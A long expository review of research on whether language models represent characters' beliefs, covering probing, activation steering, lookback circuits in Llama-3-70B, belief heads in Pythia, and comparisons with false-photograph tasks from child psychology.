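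| Story | Statement | True for the reader | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | oat milk | no | yes |

For each head, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the reader's label and another to predict the character's. A third probe predicted both at once by choosing among the four combinations in the table. Chance accuracy is 50% for each of the first two probes and 25% for the third.

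The character's label is the harder one for a linear probe. Let m be +1 if the statement fits the facts and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. Counting "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the labels are

reader's label = m
character's label = m × s

A linear probe can add m and s but can't multiply them. If a head encoded m and s only separately, a linear probe for the character's label would be right half the time. The probe can do better only if the model has already at least partly combined the two in that head.

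### What the probes found

Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. In all but the earliest layers, many heads predicted the reader's label accurately, and the best, in layer 14, reached 97.8%. Most heads were no better than chance on the character's label, but a small group in the middle layers did much better, with accuracy above 80% according to the paper's main text. However, when Zhu and colleagues averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the best head scored 78.3%, and the ten best were all in layer 10.

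That best head was correct on 80.7% of the true-belief items and 76.2% of the false-belief items. A head that encoded only the reader's label would have scored 100% and 0%, so this one encoded something closer to the character's point of view. The results for DeepSeek-7B, which the paper plots without giving numbers, are similar, with the reader's label easier to decode than the character's.

The researchers reduced each head's output to two dimensions to see how true and false statements were arranged. In some heads, a straight line separated true from false statements for the reader, but no line did so for the character. In others, one line separated the reader's labels and a different line separated the character's, which put the four combinations of labels in different regions. The best probe for classifying these four combinations, on a head in layer 12, scored 79.0%.

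Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that single heads encode both points of view jointly. But the four classes are simply the four combinations of m and s, and a head that holds those two facts side by side is enough to tell them apart. The probe can give the class with values m₀ and s₀ the score

m₀m + s₀s

which is 2 for the correct class and 0 or −2 for the others. The published figures suggest that the probe did some of this combining itself. A four-class answer is only correct if both labels are, so the head with 79.0% must also get the character's label right at least 79.0% of the time. Yet it is missing from the ten best heads for the two-label probe of the character's belief, the weakest of which scored 76.5%. Probes with a hidden layer, which can multiply, also scored higher overall than linear ones. The 78.3% from the two-label probe is therefore better evidence of a represented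 belief than the 79.0% from the four-class probe, even though chance is much lower for the latter.

### Steering towards the character's view

For the steering experiment, the model had to answer questions with two options, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. Zhu and colleagues chose the 16 heads whose probes did best on validation data and shifted their outputs as the model generated each token of its answer:

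x_(l+1) = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h)

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l. P_h maps it into head h, and Q_h maps the head's output back into the stream. The direction θ_h comes from the head's probe and is zero for heads outside the chosen 16. σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ_h, so α is the size of the push in standard deviations. The researchers picked α by trying a range of values.

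These are Mistral-7B's scores on the belief questions. The last column is the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "True for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "False for the reader" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "True for the character, false for the reader" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

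Without steering, the model mostly answered according to the facts of the story, whatever the character had seen. Steering along the combined direction from the four-class probe nearly doubled the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly. Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone had no useful effect, although on a simple account of belief representation it should have worked. The researchers suggest that the stronger signal for the reader's view overpowered the character's.

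Because the four-class probe can succeed by adding m and s, the combined direction may amount to "this is false" plus "the character didn't notice". Pushing the model towards either would favour the outdated answer. It would also cause mistakes when the character did notice, and accuracy on true beliefs did fall by ten points, though part of that loss came from replies that didn't follow the required format.

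The losses were larger on two other tasks, which asked what a character believes given what they do, and what the character would do next. With directions fitted to the first of these tasks, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 22% to 44% on false beliefs but fell from 91% to 61% on true ones, so its average over the two versions fell. On questions about the character's next action, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% for false beliefs and fell from 92% to 88% for true ones.

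Steering made DeepSeek-7B less sensitive to what the character had noticed, and mainly changed which answer it gave regardless of the version of the story. Its accuracy on the belief questions rose from 47% to 74% for false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% for true beliefs, and the share of stories with both versions right only went from 37% to 38%. The model therefore got exactly one version right in 46% of the stories before steering and 61% after. Because the correct answers to the two versions differ, getting exactly one right usually means giving the same answer to both. For Mistral-7B, the share with exactly one version right fell from 66% to 35%, which is a real improvement.

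To test transfer, the researchers applied the directions from the belief questions to the other two tasks:

| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, next action | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
| Mistral-7B, belief from action | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B, next action | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief from action | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

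The directions carried over fairly well to the action questions. When the task was to infer beliefs from actions, losses on true beliefs offset most of the gain on false ones.

### Twelve models and four ways to word the prompt

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on six Llama-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion. They used the same stories and labels but trained their probes on the residual stream, again at the last token.

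The reader's label was easy to decode in every model. Accuracy reached 95% even on the smallest Pythia model and approached 100% within a few layers on larger models. The character's label could be decoded only from the middle layers on, and accuracy varied widely between models, from about 80% for Llama-2-13B to only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on less than a sixth as much text. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions or hold conversations helped the smaller ones most, adding up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B but very little for Llama-2-70B. The comparison between Llama-2 and Pythia may be skewed because Llama-2 came out after BigToM, so its training data might have included the stories. Pythia's training data is public and does not include them.

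In the early layers, the probes for the character's label scored below 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues found the same problem when they reproduced the earlier study, whose code raises any score below chance to 50%. They attribute the low scores to overfitting, and when they cut training to fewer than ten iterations for one model, its probes scored at chance. But overfitting to noise alone should produce chance accuracy. Scores below chance could arise if versions of the same story were in both the training and the test data. Each story has two items that are true for the character and two that are false. If three are in the training data, two of them have the opposite label to the fourth, so a probe that merely recognised the story would get the fourth wrong.

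In one of two control experiments, the researchers shuffled the labels at random, and the probes' accuracy dropped to chance. They conclude that the original probes had not relied on spurious patterns, but any probe would pass this control, including one that relied entirely on superficial clues. Labels shuffled item by item contain nothing that could carry over to new items, unlike the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task. In the other control, the researchers reduced the activations to between 2 and 1,000 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Much smaller probes recovered most of the accuracy, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule out clues in the wording.

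The experiments with prompts were more revealing. The researchers changed the text in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added a second statement taken from a different story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story.
- They stated the character's initial belief in the story.

Only the last of these improved the accuracy of the probes for the character's label. The other three generally lowered it, even the one about timing, which should have removed an ambiguity. Probes for the reader's label stayed at around 95% accuracy or more throughout. A few stray words wouldn't change a person's idea of what Noor believes, so whatever the probes detect is less stable than a belief attribution should be.

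### Correcting answers by adding a vector

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. They computed the difference in mean activations between correct and incorrect answers to the same stories, then added this vector to the residual stream at every position after the prompt. They computed the vector from belief questions only but applied it to all three tasks. The table shows how often the Llama-2 chat models answered both versions of a story correctly before and after steering.

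| Model | Belief | Next action | Belief from action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% → 57% | 37% → 53% | 55% → 57% |
| 13B | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
| 70B | 56% → 89% | 52% → 60% | 52% → 80% |

The gains for the two larger models are much bigger than those from steering attention heads, which took the 13B model from 47% to 59% on the belief questions. But the paper lists a separate layer and strength for each cell of its results, so the scores for true beliefs, false beliefs and both together can come from three different interventions. For the base version of Llama-2-13B, the paper reports 85% on true beliefs, 88% on false beliefs and 66% on both. A single intervention with the first two scores would get both right in at least 73% of the stories, not 66%. The options also included a strength of zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the table could hardly show a loss.

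Some of the smaller models' scores may have nothing to do with beliefs. Without steering, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 44% on all three tasks for true beliefs, for false beliefs and for both together. The most likely explanation is that it always chose the option in the same position. The chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55% on two of the tasks, about what it would get by always choosing the other position. The base version's rise from 44% to 54% for both together after steering could then mostly reflect a switch from one position to the other.

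### Video models, and steering in 2025 and 2026

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extended the method to models that process video. Its test, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of short videos and texts in which two agents move between three rooms, and a closed door hides what happens behind it. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many attention heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished correct from incorrect beliefs. The "incorrect" examples could have either a wrong conclusion or the wrong agent's view of events, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting whose view the input contained, which is visible in the video.

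Steering the most accurate heads raised the share of stories in which LLaVA-Next-Video answered both versions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0%, and raised Qwen2-VL's share from 23.6% to 31.2%. The Qwen2-VL figures, like those for Llama-2-13B, are inconsistent. Its reported scores were 60.4% on true beliefs and 97.4% on false ones, which would mean it got both right in at least 57.8% of the stories.

The unsteered scores also show why tests should include true-belief questions. Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, apparently because it treated nearly every story as a false-belief task.

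*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) left out that half of the test. The paper appears in the proceedings of a January 2026 workshop, *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Chulo and Joshi applied contrastive activation addition to Gemma-3-4B, and its accuracy on 1,000 false-belief items from BigToM rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still did worse than guessing. The paper reports that 217 answers changed from wrong to right, and the net gain of 142 means that about 75 changed from right to wrong. The steering vectors also came from BigToM, and the paper doesn't say that the test excluded the stories used to fit them.

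The paper's main claim is that emotional processing explains the improvement. The researchers trained probes for 45 mental activities, such as perceiving emotions or questioning an assumption, on short texts that Gemma had written. After steering, the probes for perceiving and valuing emotions were active in more layers, and the probe for questioning assumptions was active in fewer. This is only a correlation. To show causation, the researchers would have to block the emotional directions and see whether the improvement disappeared.

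*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), the other recent study, used negotiation and persuasion dialogues instead of stories. The researchers had one copy of a model read a dialogue, then patched its activations from one layer into a second copy, which answered questions such as how much a negotiator wants firewood. Answers were most accurate with activations from the early layers. For one negotiator's desires, Llama-3-8B scored 37% with activations from layer 0, 41% from layer 2 and 2% from layer 24.

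Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, but the probes in the story experiments found characters' beliefs only in the middle layers. The difference probably comes from the method. Early activations are still close to the original text, and the second copy is a complete language model that can work out the answer from them. The high score at layer 0, before the model has done much processing, fits this explanation.

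The paper's "steering" is a form of training. The researchers adjusted small sets of added weights in the early layers until the second copy answered correctly, which raised the score at layer 24 from 2% to 51%. Human judges also rated the dialogue's reasoning about the other person's mental state at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.165 for the original Llama-3-8B and 0.310 for a more extensive form of fine-tuning. These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence about what the original model represented, because training can create a representation that wasn't there before.

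### Does the statement create the representation?

The story probes read the activations only after the model has processed a statement about the milk. They can show that the model evaluates the statement from Noor's point of view, but not that it worked out her belief while reading the story.

In defence of the result, the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" never mentions Noor, and the prompt doesn't ask the model to do anything with it. The model could process it without considering what she would think, yet some attention heads in Mistral-7B evidently encode this. The prompt does give a hint by introducing the statement with the word "Belief". The steering experiments on stories include direct questions about characters' beliefs or actions.

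van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, suggest that models may draw on what they know about beliefs only when the text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. They propose altering belief representations while a model plays a game such as Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Good play there requires reasoning about what others know, although nobody asks about it. They knew of no experiment of this kind.

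A simpler check would be to probe the last word of the story, before the statement appears. BigToM isn't well suited to this because nearly every story has different objects, so few labels apply to all stories. One that does is whether the character's belief matches the facts, but the final sentence usually reveals this by stating whether the character noticed the event. Stories that reused the same few objects and ended with an unrelated sentence would work better. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) instead traces the computation step by step.

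### Does the wording give the label away?

A probe may be able to predict the reader's label from the statement alone, without the story. In most of the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the event spoils something: a cat crushes the tomatoes, the flowers wilt or a projector loses power. A statement that something is damaged, empty or switched off is therefore usually true for the reader. This would help explain how a model with 70 million parameters reached 95%. It also makes the reader's label poor evidence of what the researchers call the model's own belief.

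The character's label is harder to predict from the words alone, because the same statement matches the character's belief in one version and contradicts it in the other. But a rule that checked whether the last sentence mentions that the character noticed the event, and then whether the statement matches the event, would get nearly every item right. A floor that included this rule would leave almost no headroom in Garg's sense. Neither group of researchers reports a baseline that uses only the words.

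The best reply to this objection comes from ToMi, an older test whose stories don't spell out who noticed what. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves the belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Zhu and colleagues found that the attention heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86. Adding the BigToM directions to Mistral-7B raised its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions left it at 63.3%. Particular phrases in BigToM can't explain this, so the model must be using something more general. That could still be a record of who witnessed an event rather than of what they believe.

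### Does a higher score mean a changed belief?

Zhu and colleagues have good evidence that their steering does more than disturb the model. Steering along random directions had little effect, and Mistral-7B's score on a broad test of general knowledge barely changed, from 57.5% to 57.7%. But a direction could improve answers about beliefs without representing a belief.

Some of the errors that steering corrected, for instance, were only in how the model reported its choice. When asked whether a teacher thinks his projector is ready or switched off, the unsteered model chose the letter for "switched off" but then wrote that he believes it is ready to use, so it could already describe his false belief. The steered model gave the right answer without a letter.

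The vectors that Bortoletto and colleagues used may partly represent correctness in general, because each is the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. To check for side effects, the researchers also tested steering on stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play, and it improved those answers too. This suggests that steering did no damage, but a vector that steers the model towards correct answers could also produce the improvement. So could one that steers it towards the original state of affairs, since that state never changes in these stories.

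None of the three BigToM tasks includes a control question about the facts, like the one in the Sally-Anne experiment. A steered model could therefore score well on the false-belief questions even if it would also wrongly answer "oat milk" when asked what is really in the pitcher.

The direction could pass that check and still not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports attention heads that track any divergence between a representation and the current state of the world.

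## How Llama-3-70B works out what a character believes

A probe can show that a character's belief is readable from a language model's activations, but not how the model computed it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, ICLR 2026) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets from the words of a story to an answer about what a character believes.

### Two characters and two containers

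In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one character believes is in one container. For Carla and the cup, the answer is "coffee". For Bob and the cup, it is "unknown", because nothing in the story suggests that Bob saw what Carla did. Other versions add two sentences about who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer for Bob and the cup becomes "coffee".

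Each prompt begins with instructions to track every character's beliefs. They specify that a character forms a belief only by acting or by watching someone else act, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown".

The researchers wrote these stories, which they call CausalToM, because patching works best with pairs of stories that differ in one respect. Changing one detail of a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent. In one, opening a gate causes a flood, so the flood makes no sense if the gate stays shut. CausalToM's templates can combine any of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

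Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly without the sentences about visibility and 92% with them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% and 9% correctly. The researchers analysed only models that scored above 80% in both conditions. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories and only questions that the model answered correctly.

### One piece of information in two places

Prakash and colleagues found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half to the coat and gives the other to the owner, and matching the halves later retrieves the coat. In the model, the stored information is the payload, the half that stays with it is the address, and the half that moves to a later position in the text is the pointer.

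Attention does the matching. A head at the later position t compares its query q_t with the key k_s from each earlier position s, and gives position s a weight proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the two vectors. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, but the query made from one has to match the key made from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled match is 5 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer". The head then gives "coffee" e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much weight, or about 98% of the total for the two words. Nearly everything it brings forward from them therefore comes from "coffee".

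This method is useful because the model processes a story without information about which question will follow. Storing facts with addresses lets it retrieve the relevant one later, without preparing an answer to every possible question.

### From "Carla" to "coffee"

The tickets contain what the researchers call ordering identifiers, which record whether a character, object or state is the first or second of its kind in the story, regardless of the word used for it. Bob is character 1, the bottle is object 1 and beer is state 1, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2.

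Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and every token passes through all of them, so the layer numbers give the order of the steps. For the question about Carla and the cup, they are as follows:

1. In layers 20–34, the positions of "Carla" and "cup" in the story carry the identifiers "character 2" and "object 2".
2. Attention copies both identifiers to the position of "coffee", which comes later in the sentence. In layers 33–38, that position carries them as an address, with "state 2" as the payload. The position of "beer" carries the identifiers for Bob and the bottle in the same way.
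3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their identifiers reach those words and then the final token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". They arrive by layer 34 and serve as pointers.
4. The pointers match the address at "coffee", and attention brings "state 2" to the colon. This is the binding lookback.
5. The colon carries "state 2" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, that identifier acts as a new pointer, matches the position of "coffee" again and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

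The model therefore goes back to the same word twice, first for its number and then for its content. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointers are "character 1" and "object 2", a pair that matches neither address. The researchers' pseudocode has no branch for this case, so their account does not explain how a failed match produces "unknown".

### Testing each step with matched stories

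To test the answer lookback, the researchers paired the original story above, where the correct answer is "coffee", with a matched story. In the matched story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, but the correct answer is "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the final colon from the run on the matched story into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

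Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, which shows that the vector already carried the word. Patching in layers 34–52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The lookback account predicts this error. The correct drink in the matched story is the first one mentioned, so the colon's vector carries "state 1", and state 1 in the original story is beer.

The tests of the other steps used different pairs:

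| What the researchers patched | Layers with the predicted effect | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Character and container words, holding the drink words fixed | 20–34 | coffee → beer |
| Both drink words | 33–38 | coffee → beer |
| The final colon, before the answer lookback | 34–52 | coffee → beer |
| The final colon, after the answer lookback | after 56 | coffee → tea |

For the drink words, the matched story had the same names, containers and drinks, but its two sentences were in reverse order. The researchers replaced the vectors for "coffee" and "beer" with those from the matched story, in which coffee came first and beer second. Both words stayed the same, so only the information attached to them could have changed the answer.

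The test on the character and container words needed an extra step because the address and the pointer both derive from the identifiers at those words. Changing the identifiers should change both copies together, and as expected, the answer stayed the same. It changed only when the researchers also froze the drink words, so that the address kept its old value while the pointer took the new one.

They also narrowed most of the patches to a small part of the vector:

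h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o comes from the original story and h_c from the matched one. The matrix W selects a few directions, and I is the identity matrix, so everything outside those directions stays unchanged. The researchers trained W to select directions that produce the predicted answer, and Liu and Chen found that this kind of search can mislead. But patching whole vectors, which involves no search, led to the same conclusions.

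A weakness of the two-container stories is that the predicted wrong answer is often the only other drink mentioned. A patch that only stopped the model from answering "coffee" might also have produced "beer". The narrow range of layers makes this explanation less likely, as does a test with three characters, three containers and three drinks, which the researchers ran on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In that test, picking one of the other drinks at random would give the predicted answer only half the time. The researchers conclude that Qwen uses the same two lookbacks.

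### When one character can see the other

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob's name still has no link to the coffee, so the binding lookback alone can't retrieve the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, based on a visibility identifier that the model creates at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer.

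To test this, they patched from stories in which Bob can see Carla into stories in which he can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee":

- Patching only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10–23.
- Patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31.
- Patching both worked from layer 10 onwards, including in layers 24–31, where neither patch worked alone.

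The researchers attribute the gap to the address and pointer being in separate places at that point, so changing either one leaves them mismatched. This fits the lookback account well, but a gap could also appear if the model moved the information forward in parts, because neither position would then hold enough of it to change the answer.

It is less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to the earlier sentence about the observed character, to the first visibility sentence, or to both. Each change made the patches less successful. Some of this effect persisted even when attention resumed after layer 15, by which point the characters' identifiers should already have formed.

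They speculate that the retrieved information is the observed character's identifier. If so, the model answers the question about Bob and the cup partly by looking up what Carla put in it. This would be an efficient way to work out what Bob learned by watching her, but it would not require a separate record of Bob's belief.

### What exists before the question

The word "coffee" comes before the question, so the model computes all the information at that word's position while reading the story. This information includes the identifiers of the character, the container and the drink, and the link between them. The model also forms the visibility identifier before the question.

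The pointers can form only once the question names a character and a container. The model also retrieved the right drink and used the visibility information only at the question and answer tokens. In these experiments, then, the model recorded unprompted who put what where and who could see whom, but it worked out Bob's belief about the cup only when asked.

A probe applied at the last word of the story could therefore fail to find Bob's belief, even in a model that answers nearly every question correctly. At that point, the model would have all the information it needs for the answer but would not yet have combined it.

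Two features of the prompts complicate this conclusion. The instructions come before the story and ask the model to track beliefs, so even the information it stores during the story is partly prompted. It might store less when reading an ordinary story. The visibility sentences also come immediately before the question. If the story continued after them, the model might update Bob's belief at a later sentence. Finally, the researchers searched for the variables in their own account, which doesn't rule out a record of Bob's belief somewhere else.

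A better test would omit the instructions, put the visibility sentences in the middle, and end with several sentences about something else. Researchers could then patch only those final sentences to see whether this changes the answer about Bob.

### Other models, other stories and longer lists

The researchers repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and found the same lookbacks. They patched only whole vectors in these models because narrower patches would have taken too much computation. In stories with three characters, all three models could answer the questions when there were no visibility sentences, but none could do so consistently when there were. The evidence for the visibility lookback therefore comes only from stories with two characters.

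The evidence from BigToM, whose stories are more varied, is preliminary. Patching the final token of the prompt redirected Llama-3-70B to the story's other answer in layers 33–51 and carried over the matched story's answer after layer 59. These ranges are close to those for CausalToM. The visibility experiment also gave a similar pattern: patching the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26. But the directions that carried the information differed significantly between the two datasets, so an intervention fitted to one might fail on the other, even though the model goes through the same steps in both.

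Ordering identifiers become less reliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve linked items, such as who loves which food. Suppose that in the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the matched text, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. The final token's vector is then patched from the matched text into the original. If the vector encodes a position, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the original list. If it encodes Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it encodes a direct pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

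With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the results in the middle. There, the models relied more on the other two kinds of information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combined effect with a score for each group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve around the position i_P, and σ is larger for positions in the middle of the list. The other two terms each apply to a single group, either the one containing the name (i_L) or the one containing the word that the direct pointer refers to (i_R). The weights are fitted to the model's behaviour. On one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating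 all groups as equally likely. The model probably handles a scene with twenty characters somewhat differently from the one with Bob and Carla.

### The stories contain no false beliefs

Each container in CausalToM receives one drink and keeps it, so a character either has a true belief about its contents or has no belief about them. No character has an outdated, false belief like Sally's.

In the tests of the binding lookback, the answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is also what the cup contains, so a model that ignored the word "believe" would still answer correctly. The questions cover each combination of character and container, but none asks only what a container holds. The binding and answer lookbacks could therefore be the ordinary way the model retrieves linked items, as in the lists of people and foods. Sahin and colleagues likewise connect the lookback to attention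 heads that retrieve many kinds of information.

The cases where Bob's answer should be "unknown" and the effect of the visibility sentences are the best evidence that the model uses something specific to a character's point of view. The BigToM experiments do include false beliefs, and patching the visibility information in those stories changed the model's answer to the one that fits the other belief. These experiments are the closest the study comes to the Sally-Anne test, but the researchers could not repeat all their experiments on the BigToM stories.

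The questions also test only first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world. A second-order question would ask what Bob thinks Carla believes. The three lookbacks don't explain how the model would keep Bob's view of Carla's belief separate from her actual belief.

### Belief heads that form early in training

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that most affect its answers about beliefs. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models, with people setting the goals. In one project, the system tested models on statements such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". The model then had to complete a sentence about either where James thinks the final is or where it actually is, New Jersey.

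The system ranked attention heads by how sensitive the correct answers were to their weights. For each weight θ_i, it averaged the squared gradient of the correct answer's score s over the test items:

F_i = average of (∂s/∂θ_i)²

It added up these values within each head, excluded heads that also mattered strongly for plain factual questions, and set the output of the remaining candidates to zero. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

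| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on what James thinks | Accuracy on reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

Removing random heads had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. The system found similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5, although the larger models used many more heads to answer questions about reality.

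Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout training, so the system could also test when the heads became important. Accuracy on James's belief was already high after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while accuracy on reality rose later and more gradually. As each ability improved, removing the corresponding group of heads had a larger effect. The detailed timeline is for Pythia-1B, and the OLMo results identify heads in the finished models.

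The early start suggests a simpler explanation than belief attribution. The prompt states James's belief outright, so the model can complete the second sentence by copying "Los Angeles" from the first. The three later heads may stop the model from copying when the question is about reality, which would explain why removing them raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. This explanation is incomplete, because removing a head that only copied should have improved answers about reality, but they got slightly worse.

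Completing these sentences doesn't require inferring a belief from what James has seen. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that this difference affects how Qwen2.5-7B answers. Changing which event a character saw reversed the model's answer about an inferred belief in 99% of cases, but adding a clause about visibility never changed its answer about a stated belief.

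*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested the harder ability with 192 passages in which someone moves an object. The model has to infer where another character will look for it, based on whether that character saw the move. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance throughout training. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 improved, and only late in pretraining. Even then, they beat chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence used a verb such as "thinks", and they did worse than chance when it described the character looking for the object. Pythia's belief heads evidently don't enable it to pass a false-belief test.

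Wang and colleagues also amplified the heads while the model ran, choosing which group to amplify with a probe that identified the type of question. Overall accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B. Pythia-410M gained the most even though the system had failed to identify a clean set of belief heads in it, so an improvement of this kind is weak evidence about where the computation takes place.

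### A few sensitive parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for individual weights instead of heads. They used squared gradients to find the weights that mattered most for false-belief stories. From these they excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary text, and they replaced the rest with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. According to Stevens News, the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study that August as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*.

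Changing about one weight in 100,000 often lowered a model's scores significantly. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight kinds of question fell from 67% to 43%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 62% to 49%. Changing the same number of random weights had no such effect. But the researchers tried 25 proportions of weights for each model and reported the one that lowered scores the most, so these drops are larger than is typical.

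These weights are not specific to beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell from 92.5% to 65% on questions about a character who had been told what was in a bag, where the right answer is what the bag actually contains. Most models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word and scored lower on a broad test of knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score fell, but its accuracy on one kind of false-belief question rose from 87.5% to 96%.

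Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on each token's position in the text. Many heads normally place much of their attention on the first token, where it has little effect. Changing the sensitive weights shifted some of that attention to other tokens. The average score of Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding, rose from 62% to 63%.

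A lookback depends on matching queries and keys, so disturbing them could plausibly disrupt it, along with almost anything else that depends on finding an earlier word. However, the researchers didn't test for ordering identifiers, which encode information such as "second drink in the story" rather than a token's position in the text.

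## Beliefs, photographs and Python variables: is the mechanism specific to minds?

A lookback can retrieve any stored item with a matching address, so it could retrieve the contents of an old photograph as well as a character's belief. To test whether a model has a mechanism specific to minds, researchers need a task that resembles the Sally-Anne test but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Deborah Zaitchik designed one for children in 1990. Sally puts her marble in the basket, and someone takes a Polaroid of the scene. While the picture develops, Anne moves the marble to the box. The child is then asked where the marble is in the picture.

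According to the abstract on PsychTable, preschoolers found the photograph task no easier than the belief task, and Zaitchik concluded that they had a general problem with representations. But many psychologists took later results as evidence of a mechanism dedicated to minds. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) reviews evidence that autistic children did poorly on false-belief tasks but excelled on false-photograph tasks. Brain-imaging studies found that the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about photographs.

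The psychologist Josef Perner pointed out that the comparison is flawed, because the photograph correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally's belief is wrong about where it is now. A closer match is a signpost that still points to the playground after an ice-cream van has moved to the church. Leekam reports that typical children's scores on sign tasks correlate strongly with their scores on belief tasks, and that autistic children do poorly on both.

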